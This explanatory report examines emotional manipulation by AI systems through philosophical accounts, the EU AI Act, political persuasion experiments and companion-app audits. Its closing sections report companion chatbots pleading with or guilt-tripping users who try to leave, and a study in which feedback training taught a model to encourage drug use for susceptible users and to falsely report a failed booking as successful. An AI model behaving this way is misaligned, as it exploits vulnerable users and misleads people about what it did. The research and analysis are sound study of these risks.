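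- **The disclosing chatbot.** The same chatbot first tells customers that it reads their messages for signs of distress.

The campaign uses targeting, which means choosing who receives a message. The chatbot uses state adaptation, which means changing a message during an interaction in response to the recipient's inferred state at that moment. The table applies each definition to the four cases.

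| Case | Too little deliberation (Sunstein) | Hidden influence (Susser and colleagues) | Faulty beliefs, desires or emotions (Noggle) | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend | No | No | No | No |
| Campaign | Depends on framing and omissions | Probably yes | No, if the campaign thinks the fear is fitting | Probably not |
| Chatbot | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the seller thinks the loan is a poor choice | Yes, if the terms are unfair |
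| Disclosing chatbot | Yes, unless the notice helps the customer deliberate | No, if the customer understands the notice | Same as without disclosure | Same as without disclosure |

The friend who waits for a calm moment to share news is the easiest case. Waiting helps the other person take in the news, and they could easily guess the reason for it. It would be different if the friend waited until the other person was too tired to ask questions. The philosopher Shlomo Cohen might call even waiting for a calm moment manipulation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argues in a 2025 book that manipulation has no sharp boundary and is not typically bad, because people constantly use non-rational influence to smooth over awkwardness and insecurity.

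The accounts disagree most about the campaign. Voters probably do not know they received the warning because software judged them to be afraid, so the influence is hidden even though every word is true. On Noggle's account, the accurate message is manipulative if the campaign's staff privately think the closure will not affect anyone's care, but not if they believe the closure is a real danger and fear is a fitting response. Sunstein's definition concerns the message itself. A warning that leaves out a new emergency department opening two miles away would give voters too little to deliberate with. He also allows campaigns some latitude, because everyone knows they want votes.

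The chatbot's customer is reasonably distressed about a broken washing machine, but that distress is no reason to borrow at a high rate. On Noggle's account, the offer is manipulative if the seller hopes the distress will tempt the customer into a loan the seller considers unwise. It is not manipulative if the seller sincerely believes that distressed customers need quick credit. The philosopher Gillian Brock raised a similar objection about a sincere advertiser. Noggle compares this advertiser to someone who sincerely preaches that the earth is flat, who is mistaken and perhaps open to criticism, but is not lying. The reply is consistent, but it makes manipulation depend on private beliefs, which Noggle accepts are very hard to establish.

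A chatbot trained to increase sales could learn that distressed customers accept credit more often, without anyone at the company intending this or even knowing about it. Sunstein and Noggle both hold that manipulation requires intention. The philosopher Michael Klenk's account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, handles this case better. Klenk holds that manipulators are negligent because they disregard whether their method shows the other person any reasons to do what the manipulator wants. That would cover a company that trains a chatbot on sales figures and never checks how it makes the sales.

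Disclosure can make hidden influence open, but only if the notice is specific enough. Customers who read "We analyse messages to improve our service" would not learn that they were offered credit because they seemed upset. Sunstein, in *These Are the Silent Manipulations Most People Don't Notice*, lists burying key terms in fine print as a form of manipulation, so a badly placed notice could itself be manipulative.

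Even a clear notice would not satisfy Sunstein or Noggle. Sunstein argues that subliminal advertising would remain objectionable even if a cinema announced it beforehand, and Noggle points out that people can know someone is playing on their emotions and still give in. They have the better argument about the chatbot that gives notice, because the notice does not make the customer any less distressed, and someone with a flooded kitchen is unlikely to stop and reflect on it.

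Nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips pose the same problem for the hidden-influence account, because most people would call them manipulative although the target usually notices them. Defenders of the account can reply that open pressure is a different wrong, and the separate definition of exploitation covers a chatbot that discloses its influence but charges unfair rates. But then many ordinary examples no longer count as manipulation. In 2025 Noggle proposed a broader theory, in which manipulation works by inducing a mistake. The mistake may be a faulty belief or emotion, or giving in to pressure against one's better judgment.

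Sunstein's definition has the opposite weakness, because "sufficiently" can cover almost anything. It is unclear how much someone should deliberate before buying a £400 washing machine. Sunstein accepts this vagueness as appropriate and concedes that the definition may miss some cases. People do not normally deliberate about whom they find attractive, for example, but someone could still try to manipulate that attraction.

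### Whether appeals to emotion are manipulative in themselves

One argument for considering emotional appeals manipulative is that emotion works faster than reflection. A frightening image can change what someone does before they have considered whether the danger is likely. People who could make their case with facts but choose to frighten their audience also invite suspicion. Sunstein asks why someone who has another person's interests at heart would not try to persuade them, and suggests that manipulators often have their own agendas.

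The opposing argument is that emotions can fit the facts or fail to fit them. Fear is appropriate when a tornado is approaching, and someone who felt nothing would have misunderstood the situation. Noggle draws on the philosopher Ronald de Sousa's view that emotions make important things stand out from the other information competing for a person's attention. A vivid description of starving children may therefore help a listener give their suffering the weight it deserves. Noggle calls this moral persuasion and does not consider it manipulative.

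A purely factual message can also leave people with a poorer understanding than an emotional one. Smokers may know the statistics and still fail to appreciate what lung disease would be like. Sunstein suggests that if graphic warnings on cigarette packets improve understanding, there is a good argument that they are not manipulative. If they only produce disgust, they need some other justification, such as the number of lives they save.

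There is a stronger case against objecting to emotional appeals in general, because that would condemn asking people to imagine themselves in someone else's position, which is a normal part of moral argument. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, accepting that emotions can be reasonable doesn't settle which appeals are manipulative. Noggle's examples suggest checking whether the emotion suits the facts, whether it is relevant to the decision, and whether it gives one consideration too much weight. Jill's anxiety about her job and the customer's distress about the washing machine both suit the facts but aren't relevant to the decision.

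People will disagree about how strong an emotion an event warrants, and Noggle acknowledges that there may be no objective standard for whether it calls for anger or only annoyance. The judgment is also harder when messages are accurate but selective. A campaign could send a frightened voter ten accurate warnings and no reassuring facts. Each warning might justify some fear, but together they could make the voter far more afraid than the full evidence would.

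### Article 5(1)(a) and (b) of the AI Act

Article 5(1)(a) bans some manipulation by AI systems. According to the European Commission's guidelines on prohibited practices, all four of these conditions must hold:

1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques aim to distort behaviour materially, or have that effect. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
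4. The result causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

Subliminal techniques operate outside conscious awareness, for example by flashing an image too briefly for the viewer to notice. Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information. The Act does not define purposefully manipulative techniques, but the Commission describes them as designed, or objectively aiming, to influence behaviour in ways that undermine autonomy and free choice. They typically rely on cognitive biases, psychological vulnerabilities or a person's circumstances. One example the Commission gives is a system that tailors highly persuasive messages to someone's personal data.

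The ban is broader than some of the philosophical accounts of manipulation. The Commission includes techniques that people notice but cannot resist. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* also notes that the ban can apply to manipulation nobody intended. According to the Commission, a system may learn manipulative techniques from its training data or from the feedback used to train it. The Commission makes an exception for incidental manipulation if the provider has taken appropriate precautions against significant harm.

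In another respect the ban is much narrower, because the Act requires significant harm. None of the three philosophical accounts requires harm, and a person can be better off for having been manipulated. The Commission says the harm may be physical, psychological, financial or economic. Relevant factors include how severe and lasting it is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. One reason for this kind of limit, according to Sunstein, is that manipulation is so common in advertising, politics and family life that the drawbacks of a general ban would far outweigh its benefits.

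Article 5(1)(b) bans AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, if they materially distort behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. It does not require a subliminal, manipulative or deceptive technique. Emotional distress is not itself a listed vulnerability. A system that exploits someone's distress over unpaid rent might fall under the ban because of their economic situation. One that exploits grief or distress over a divorce probably would not, unless the person's age, disability or social or economic situation also played a part, although Article 5(1)(a) could still apply.

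The friend is outside both bans because no AI system is involved. The campaign is probably outside them too, because lawful persuasion is not prohibited, the warning is accurate, and a vote does not usually cause the voter significant physical, psychological or financial harm. Using inferred fear could still count as a manipulative technique, so a campaign that caused frightened people severe anxiety would be more likely to be prohibited.

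Under the Commission's guidelines, a chatbot would probably be banned, subject to a case-by-case assessment, if it were designed to use subliminal messages, or to exploit emotional dependency or specific vulnerabilities in advertisements, to push people into significantly harmful financial decisions. A shop whose chatbot steers distressed customers into debts they cannot repay would be doing something similar. A loan that a customer pays off in three months at an extra cost of £40 would probably not cause enough harm for the ban to apply.

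Disclosure would matter less in law than it does under the hidden-influence account. The Commission says that to make an informed decision, a person must understand the options, the risks and how the system might affect their behaviour. A notice that the chatbot reads distress does not explain that distress may make the customer more likely to accept expensive credit. Even a customer who understood this might be unable to resist the offer.

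The harm requirement also leaves a gap for small losses. If 10,000 distressed customers each paid an unnecessary £40, the shop would gain £400,000. The number of people affected helps determine whether harm is significant, but the Commission says the effects on individuals must always be significant too. The shop would therefore probably escape the AI Act's ban on manipulation. It could still break EU consumer law, which prohibits misleading or aggressive practices that are likely to lead an average consumer to make a buying decision they would not otherwise have made.

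## Political messages tailored to emotion

A campaign that can infer what voters feel could use this for targeting, like the one that warned frightened voters about their local emergency department. It could also tailor the message to its recipient. An anxious voter might then read about longer ambulance journeys, and an angry one about the politician who wants the department closed. With state adaptation, a campaign's chatbot might detect irritation in a voter's reply and switch to a gentler argument.

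Political advertisers frequently select audiences using personal data, including inferred data, and usually tailor the content as well, according to the recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/900* (2024) on political advertising. Many experiments have tested tailoring, but almost all tailored messages to stable traits such as age, party or personality. The most direct test of adapting to a person's momentary state is a laboratory experiment with 24 people. None of these experiments establishes whether any campaign adapts its messages to voters' momentary emotions.

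The best-known case of targeting is Cambridge Analytica, a consulting firm that used Facebook data from 50 million voters to target ads during the 2016 US presidential election. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) note in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* that researchers have struggled to establish how well such methods work, despite years of press coverage. The firm was known for personality profiles, which describe stable traits rather than passing emotions.

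For Facebook's emotional contagion study, published in 2014, researchers withheld some positive or negative posts from the news feeds of about 689,000 users for one week in 2012 without telling them. Users who saw fewer positive posts then wrote slightly fewer positive words and slightly more negative ones, a difference of at most about one word in a thousand. The researchers did not choose posts to match each user's inferred emotions or try to change anyone's politics.

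### Tailoring to stable traits

Experiments on tailored messages have produced conflicting results, partly because they measure different things. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT write ads and political appeals for people with particular traits, and tested them on 1,788 people in seven small studies. In one, 192 people divided 100 points among five speeches for climate action, each written to appeal to a different moral value. People who cared more about fairness, loyalty or authority gave more points to the matching speech. Matching made no clear difference for the other two values, care and purity.

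In a stricter version of the experiment, each of 320 people saw only one climate speech. They rated it as more persuasive if it matched their politics, but they were not measurably more willing to donate to the politician.

In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting in the age of generative artificial intelligence*, Simchon and colleagues (2024) used ten political ads that had run on Facebook in the UK. A language model scored how strongly each ad would appeal to people who are open to new experiences. In samples of 440 and 804 people, participants rated ads as more persuasive when the ads more closely matched their own openness.

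Hackenburg and Margetts measured participants' opinions rather than their ratings of the messages, because people can call an ad persuasive without changing their minds. GPT-4 wrote a message of about 200 words for each participant on one of four political issues. Some messages drew on up to nine facts that the participant had supplied, such as age, religion and party. Others drew on false details about the participant or on none. The final sample was 8,587 Americans, including a control group that read nothing.

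Support for the position in the message was 6.2 percentage points higher than in the control group after a generic message, 4.8 points higher after a correctly tailored one and 3.1 points higher after a wrongly tailored one. Only the difference between the generic and wrongly tailored messages was statistically significant. Adding more facts about the reader did not help. On digital privacy, correctly and wrongly tailored messages each raised support by 8.0 points.

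One explanation Hackenburg and Margetts offer for their result is that GPT-4 relied on stereotypes. A message for "a religious Republican woman" may annoy a woman who fits the description but doesn't hold the stereotypical views. They also tested only one model and one way of prompting it. Two members of Matz's team cautioned against reading the result as proof that AI tailoring fails. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) agreed and said they expected later experiments to find some advantage.

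*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that customised messages on controversial US issues were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

In one debate experiment, personal information seemed to make GPT-4 more persuasive. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) describes how 900 people debated social and political questions for about ten minutes with either GPT-4 or another person. Some opponents received the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment status and politics. When GPT-4 had this information, the odds that a participant ended up agreeing more with the opponent were 81% higher than in debates with a human opponent who lacked it. When GPT-4 also lacked the information, the odds were 22% higher, a difference that could easily be chance.

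The article originally reported that GPT-4 was also significantly more persuasive with personal information than without it. Only this comparison isolates the effect of tailoring, and it contained a calculation error. The *Author Correction* (2026) by Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues estimates the advantage at 49% higher odds, with a confidence interval from 3% lower to 128% higher. The tailored model did beat human debaters, but the experiment cannot establish that tailoring was the reason.

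By far the largest experiment suggests that personalisation makes political messages slightly more persuasive. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), later published in *Science*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues studied conversations with 19 language models about 707 political issues, with 76,977 UK adults taking part. They tried three methods of personalisation, including giving the model the participant's starting opinion and a written explanation of it. Personalisation added 0.43 percentage points to the average change in opinion, and no method added more than 1 point in any of the studies.

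Telling the model to use facts and evidence made it 2.3 points more persuasive than telling it to be as persuasive as possible, a gain about five times as large as that from personalisation. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. For a campaign that wants to mislead people, having a chatbot produce many plausible claims is therefore easier than profiling its audience.

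These results may understate what a model gains by responding to emotion. In every conversation, personalised or not, the model saw the participant's replies and could react to worry or irritation, so the 0.43 points measure the value of information about someone beyond what they reveal by talking. A conversation with GPT-4o changed opinions 41% more than a static message by the same model. Some of that difference may come from the model reacting to the person, although a conversation also leaves room for more facts.

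Wrong information about a reader can do more harm than correct information does good. Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, gave participants a ten-cent bonus to keep or divide among six cancer charities, each promoted by a short social media post. People or GPT-4.5 wrote the posts for a general audience, for readers like the participant, or for a very different group. For example, an older, religious, right-leaning man might see a post meant for young, left-leaning women with no religion.

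In the first study, with 658 people, these mismatched posts raised less money, while correctly personalised posts did no better than generic ones. In the second, with 642 people, correctly personalised posts did better, receiving 13.7% of the bonus each, compared with 11.1% for generic posts and 11.0% for mismatched ones. Ten cents is very little to give away, and cancer charities are less divisive than parties, so the exact figures probably don't carry over to elections.

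Other evidence does little to settle the question. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) found AI and human persuaders equally effective on average, but only one of its 12 estimates involved personalised messages. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026), personalised GPT-4 texts on ten political issues changed opinions no more than neutral texts did. The 835 participants saw no unpersonalised persuasive texts, so the personalisation may have helped, hurt or made no difference.

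Together, the experiments support a small average benefit from tailoring messages to stable traits, well below the effect of the argument itself. They provide little evidence about tailoring to emotions, which can change much faster than traits such as age. A voter's anger about a hospital may last an hour, and a message that suits it may work only during that time.

### Emotional appeals and political action

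Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether emotional appeals affect what people do as well as what they think. For *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, they recruited 14,779 UK adults and had models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro urge them to sign real petitions, on subjects that included nuclear disarmament and democratic reform. To sign, participants had to go to a separate website and enter their name and email address. In the second of two experiments, the share of people who signed was 19.7 percentage points higher after such a conversation than after a chat with an AI about a neutral topic.

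That experiment compared eight strategies. One told the model to arouse emotion, and others had it help people plan when to act or build up from small commitments. Participants' ratings suggest that most strategies produced the intended reactions, so the emotional conversations probably did stir people's feelings. But the emotional strategy had no special advantage. It raised signing by between 16.2 points, the result for the weakest strategy, and 20.6 points, the result for the third strongest.

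The most effective approach, at 23.7 points, let the model choose among all the strategies as the conversation went on. This was the closest the experiment came to state adaptation. The approach beat the best single strategy by only 2.5 points, and the researchers did not test whether the model was responding to participants' emotions or simply using more techniques.

The versions of the chatbot that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most people to sign, so personalisation's 0.43-point effect on opinions may be a poor guide to its effect on actions. The effect on signing was also concentrated among people who already supported the cause. Emotion recognition might therefore be more useful to a campaign for choosing whom to contact than for tailoring messages, though the experiment did not test this. A campaign could use it to find supporters who are angry enough to act but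 haven't yet done so, and send them all the same message.

Signing a petition takes little effort, and participants were paid to talk to the chatbot for about seven minutes. Most voters would close the chat window. The researchers suspect that the main obstacle is getting people to engage at all, more than finding the right technique.

### A chatbot with hidden heart-rate and pupil data

Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested state adaptation directly in *Sensed but Not Told*. Twenty-four people wore a virtual-reality headset with a built-in heart-rate sensor and cameras that measured their pupils. Each chose four statements they had a clear opinion on, from a list about AI ethics, education, the cost of living and social media. They then had four spoken conversations, each six to eight minutes long, with a chatbot that argued the opposite side. The chatbot used GPT-4 Turbo, an older model.

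In two of the conversations, each time the participant replied, the chatbot received data on how much their heart rate and pupil size had varied since its last message, along with their resting averages. It also had instructions to infer the participant's state, choose a suitable tone and adapt its argument without mentioning the signals. In the other two conversations, it had neither the data nor these instructions. Participants wore the same headset in all four conversations, so they could not tell from the equipment whether the chatbot was receiving their data.

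Participants had the first two conversations, one of each kind, before they knew about the sensing. They rated the chatbot's persuasiveness below the middle of a seven-point scale in both, at 3.75 when it had the data and instructions and 2.33 when it did not. The difference of 1.42 points is large, but with so few participants the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 0.66 to 2.17.

Halfway through, the experimenter told participants that the chatbot would now read their heart rate and pupils. In the last two conversations, the difference in ratings shrank to 0.33 points, which could be due to chance. Because these conversations always came second, tiredness or practice might also explain the change.

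Opinions moved too. The researchers analysed 93 of the 96 conversations, leaving out three in which the participant had started from a neutral position.

| Opinion after the conversation | With data and instructions | Without |
|---|---:|---:|
| Closer to the chatbot's position | 25 (53%) | 12 (26%) |
| Unchanged | 16 (34%) | 28 (61%) |
| Further away | 6 (13%) | 6 (13%) |
| Total | 47 | 46 |

These figures combine conversations from before and after participants learned of the sensing, so they do not measure the effect of hidden sensing alone. On average, opinions moved 0.57 points further towards the chatbot's position when it had the data and instructions.

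The comparison changed both the data given to the chatbot and its instructions. The data might have helped the chatbot choose better arguments, or the instruction to infer a state and pick a tone might have improved its style whatever the data showed. Some evidence supports the second explanation. With the data and instructions, 68% of the chatbot's replies contained a question mark, compared with 92% without them, and the conversations were slightly shorter. Some participants may have found statements more convincing than repeated rhetorical questions.

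An earlier test by the same researchers partly addresses this. Four judges compared replies to 63 remarks and saw signs of adaptation to emotion in 99.6% of judgements when the model had both the data and an instruction to use it, compared with 15% with the instruction alone and 3% with the data alone. The data did change what the model wrote, but the changes were not necessarily correct, and the judges did not assess how persuasive the replies were.

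A better control would give the chatbot the same instructions but another person's heart rate and pupil data. If the chatbot were just as persuasive, its success could not depend on correctly recognizing the participant's emotions. Wei and colleagues did not include this control, and they say that their results do not show accurate emotion recognition.

This experiment differed greatly from an election. Most of the topics were not electoral, and the researchers recruited participants through a university. Participants rated their opinions immediately after each conversation, so some of the change may have faded within days. In the 2025 experiment by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, about 40% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month.

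A campaign would rarely have access to a voter's pulse either, but its chatbot would have the voter's words. The more practical question is whether inferring emotions from those words makes the chatbot more persuasive, and none of these experiments isolates that effect.

### When tailoring pays

A campaign that tailors messages to emotion will sometimes get the emotion wrong. Suppose a tailored message does better than a generic one by *g* when the software reads the voter correctly, and worse by *l* when it doesn't. If the software is right with probability *p*, the average effect of tailoring is:

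*p* × *g* − (1 − *p*) × *l*

This is positive only if *p* is greater than *l* / (*g* + *l*).

Suppose that, compared with a generic message, a message tailored to a correct reading of a voter's emotion gains 1 point and one tailored to a wrong reading loses 2, perhaps because a cheerful message to a frightened voter seems callous. Tailoring then helps only if the software is right more than 2 / (1 + 2), or 67%, of the time. The best model in the test of concealed emotion described earlier was right on 38% of the English items. At that accuracy, tailoring would average 0.38 × 1 − 0.62 × 2 = −0.86 points, so the campaign should send everyone the generic message. GPT-5 was right on 67% of the apparent emotions in Chinese, and at that accuracy tailoring would do about as well as the generic message.

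The answer depends heavily on how many points a wrong reading loses. If it lost only half a point, the threshold would fall to 33%, and even the model with 38% accuracy would be worth using.

Two of the experiments tested generic, correctly tailored and wrongly tailored messages, so they give a rough idea of real values for *g* and *l*. Both tailored messages to demographic traits, and also to political information in the first experiment and to political leaning and religiosity in the second.

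| Experiment | Generic | Correct | Wrong | *g* | *l* | Accuracy needed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Hackenburg and Margetts, change in opinion (points) | 6.20 | 4.83 | 3.12 | −1.37 | 3.08 | Never pays |
| Caffier and colleagues, second study, share of bonus (%) | 11.1 | 13.7 | 11.0 | 2.6 | 0.1 | 4% |

In the first experiment, even correct tailoring did worse than the generic message, so better recognition could not have helped. In the second, mistakes did almost no harm, so nearly any accuracy would have been enough. The true values are uncertain in both cases, and the values for emotion could be quite different. Still, the contrast shows that a more accurate emotion detector helps a campaign only if the campaign also knows what to write for a frightened or angry voter.

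A campaign can also tailor messages only for the voters whose emotions its software reads most confidently. For example, the software might be right 80% of the time for the 30% of voters it is most confident about and 50% of the time for the rest, for an overall accuracy of 59%. If a correct reading gains 1 point and a wrong one loses 2, tailoring for everyone would lose an average of 0.23 points per voter. Tailoring only for the confident cases and sending everyone else the generic message would gain 0.3 × (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2) = 0.12 points per voter. Software that is wrong about many people can therefore still be useful if its confidence reliably indicates when it is right.

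A campaign can test tailored messages without knowing any of these numbers. It can send them to a random half of its list, send the generic message to the other half, and keep whichever brings in more money or sign-ups. Changes in votes are much harder to measure than donations or sign-ups, so a campaign may end up with messages that are good at raising money but have an unknown effect on the election.

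### The EU's rules on political advertising

Regulation 2024/900 has applied in full since 10 October 2025, according to the European Commission. It requires clear labels on political ads, with information such as who paid for them and how much. It also restricts targeting and ad delivery, which means using automated processing of personal data to increase an ad's reach. MEMO 98's *Transparency and Targeting of Political Advertising*, a summary by a Slovak media-monitoring group, lists these conditions for using personal data to target or deliver political ads online:

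- The data must come from the person it describes.
- That person must have given explicit and separate consent to its use for political advertising.
- Advertisers may not use minors' data.
- They may not profile people using special categories of data, such as ethnic origin or political opinions.

The campaign in the previous section, which used online posts to infer who feared losing hospital care, would probably break these rules if it bought ads in the EU. Few of those voters would have agreed to let a party use their posts this way. The inferred fear might also reveal something about a person's health, which is another special category of data under the GDPR.

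However, emotion is not itself a special category. If a voter told a party through its own website that they were worried about rising rents, and separately consented to political advertising based on what they wrote, the party could argue that it may target them as an anxious tenant. The fourth condition would still apply if the worry revealed a political opinion, as worries about housing policy easily could.

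The rules apply less clearly to messages that adapt to a voter's emotional state. The regulation's recitals define targeting as using personal data to address an ad only to particular people or to exclude them, "usually with tailored content". A campaign chatbot that anyone can open changes its argument when a voter sounds frightened, but it does not choose its audience. A regulator could argue that each answer is a separate message that the campaign addresses to one person using that person's data. According to the European Parliament, the rules cover in-house political advertising as well as paid services, so they can apply to a campaign's own tools. But the definition was written mainly with ads in mind, so whether it covers a chatbot conversation is open to dispute.

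The regulation does not restrict what political ads say. A party may run a national television ad meant to frighten viewers about hospital closures, provided it follows the labelling rules and national law. This is reasonable because everyone can see a national ad and opponents can answer it, whereas they may never learn of an ad shown only to worried people.

Large platforms responded by ending political advertising in the EU. Meta called the requirements unworkable in *Ending Political, Electoral and Social Issue Advertising in the EU* (2025), objecting in particular to the limits on targeting and delivery. It stopped running such ads on 6 October 2025, four days before the rules fully applied. Google had already announced a similar withdrawal, according to NDTV.

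Meta earns its money from personalised advertising, so it has an interest in describing limits on personalisation as unworkable. It also said it had no guarantee that regulators would accept a redesigned product. Its withdrawal went further than the law required. A small party in the EU can no longer pay to show even an untargeted, clearly labelled ad about a hospital closure on Facebook or Instagram.

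Politicians and parties can still post there without paying, and Meta's ranking software determines which users see those posts. The emotional contagion study altered the ordinary feed where such posts appear, not ads.

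## Conversational agents that exploit users' emotions

Users often tell a companion app how they feel, whereas a political campaign has to find the voters who are worried or angry. The app already has the user's attention, and usually nobody else sees its replies. Exploitation can happen in four steps. Suppose a user writes late one evening, "Nobody at work remembered my birthday."

1. The user discloses a state, in this case by describing an event without naming a feeling.
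2. The agent infers that the user is hurt and probably lonely.
3. It chooses a reply. It might suggest phoning a friend, or it might write, "I remembered. Please don't leave me tonight."
4. The company gains if the user stays longer, pays for something or gives the reply a thumbs-up.

The pleading reply probably benefits the company more, at least that evening. Many companion apps earn money from subscriptions, in-app purchases or advertising, and *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) points out that all of these bring in more when people use the app for longer.

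A company can deliberately design chatbot replies that exploit users' emotions, for instance by instructing the chatbot to discourage users from leaving. Such replies can also emerge from training without anyone planning them. If developers train a model to maximise session length, purchases or approval, the training strengthens whatever kinds of reply tend to come before those results, including pleading ones. Someone who reads only the conversation cannot tell whether the replies were instructed or learned. The company can quickly delete an instruction, but a learned behaviour may persist until the company changes what it rewards and retrains the model.

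### Replies to a goodbye

De Freitas and colleagues studied what happens when a user says goodbye to a chatbot. They first checked how often people do this and found farewells in 23% of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in about 12% of conversations in two newer collections. Longer conversations were more likely to contain a farewell, and more than half of the longest ones did.

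The researchers then audited six popular companion apps. GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges, then the researchers sent a stock farewell such as "I think I'll log off now." They did this 200 times per app, and two researchers judged whether each final reply was manipulative. The share of manipulative replies was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. The paper's headline figure of 37% is the average for these five apps. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, produced no manipulative replies, and including it lowers the share to 31% of all 1,200 farewells.

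The most common tactic, used in 34% of the manipulative replies, was to complain that the user was leaving too soon. Replies also implied that the chatbot would suffer if abandoned (21%), pressed the user to answer a question (20%), hinted at something the user would miss (16%), described physically holding the user back (13%) or ignored the user's goodbye (3%). Some replies used more than one tactic.

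The paper's abstract calls these "real farewells", but software wrote the user's side of every conversation. The audit is good evidence of how the apps treated a new user in 2025, but not of how they treat someone who has talked to the same companion every night for a year.

To test whether the tactics work, the researchers ran three experiments with more than 3,300 US adults. In the first, 1,161 people chatted for 15 minutes with Jessie, a chatbot built on GPT-4 to resemble a companion app. They then chose one of three farewells and received either a neutral goodbye or one of five manipulative replies, after which they could leave or keep talking for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of the same replies, except that the neutral one was plainer, and said whether it would make them consider giving up the app.

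| Reply to the farewell | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards | Inclination to give up the app (0–100) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Neutral | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Hint that there is one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabbing the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Demand for an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Complaint about leaving early | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Plea not to leave the chatbot | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

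The widely quoted finding that manipulation raises engagement "up to 14×" comes from the hint of "one more thing", which increased the number of messages by more than 14 times the neutral figure. The neutral figure is tiny, so the increase amounts to between three and four extra messages and 82 extra seconds. An app with millions of daily users could still gain a great deal from 82 seconds each if the effect lasted, but people who hear the same hint every night for a month may stop responding to it.

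Curiosity explained much of the hint's effect. Anger explained part of the increase in messages and words for all five replies, but not the extra time, which suggests that angry users sent a few sharp words and left. One told the pleading chatbot, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol". Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained the results. The researchers also read 250 conversations that had continued after a manipulative reply, and in 75% of them the participant repeated that they wanted to leave. Many stayed to be polite, and some offered to talk again later even after the chatbot had "grabbed" them.

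The hint was the most effective tactic. Of the five, only the hint and the complaint about leaving early did not make people significantly more inclined to give up the app. A company that tested replies on its users and kept the one that lengthened sessions most without driving users away would therefore probably end up with the hint.

### How much emotion recognition this requires

These tactics require almost no emotion recognition. The trigger was an explicit goodbye, which the researchers detected in their first datasets with a list of 60 expressions such as "gtg" and "ttyl". In the experiments, everyone in a group received the same reply whatever their mood. The hint also worked equally well on 1,160 other people whether they had talked to the chatbot for 5 or 15 minutes. A developer could have built everything except the pleasant conversation beforehand with 1990s technology.

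Better recognition could still help a company in two ways. The company could choose a tactic for each user, such as a hint for someone who would find a plea creepy, but this may gain little because the hint already did better than the other tactics on average. Recognition might be more useful with the many people who leave without saying goodbye. An app would have to detect that they were losing interest, perhaps from flatter or more distracted messages, though a simpler program could also look for slower and shorter replies.

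De Freitas and colleagues do not know whether the companies designed the replies they found or whether the models learned them, perhaps from fiction and ordinary conversation, where people sometimes beg each other to stay. Flourish produced no such replies, which shows that a companion app does not have to behave this way. But Flourish differs from the other apps in its purpose and business model, so the comparison cannot show why the others produced these replies.

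### Exploitation learned from users' approval

There is better evidence that training can produce exploitation without anyone intending it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. They had it talk to simulated users, who rated its replies thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They then trained it to produce more replies like those rated thumbs-up, and repeated the cycle.

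Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. When users said they were tempted to take drugs and approved of replies that supported them, the model learned to encourage drug use. In another scenario, it had to book a ticket with a tool that always failed. Users disliked hearing about the error, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded.

Most real users would presumably not reward a chatbot for encouraging an addiction. The researchers therefore ran a version in which only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement and the rest preferred sound advice. The model learned to tell the two groups apart and gave harmful encouragement to the susceptible users and appropriate help to everyone else.

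A made-up example shows why training an agent on user approval leads it to give harmful encouragement to susceptible users. Suppose 20 of 1,000 users are susceptible. Of the ordinary users, 90% give a thumbs-up to sound advice and 10% to harmful encouragement. Of the susceptible users, 30% give a thumbs-up to sound advice and 90% to harmful encouragement.

| What the model does | Thumbs-up from 980 ordinary users | Thumbs-up from 20 susceptible users | Total |
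|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gives everyone sound advice | 882 | 6 | 888 |
| Encourages everyone | 98 | 18 | 116 |
| Encourages only susceptible users | 882 | 18 | 900 |

Targeting earns the most approval, although it raises average satisfaction only from 88.8% to 90%. A developer who looked at the average might well be pleased with the increase.

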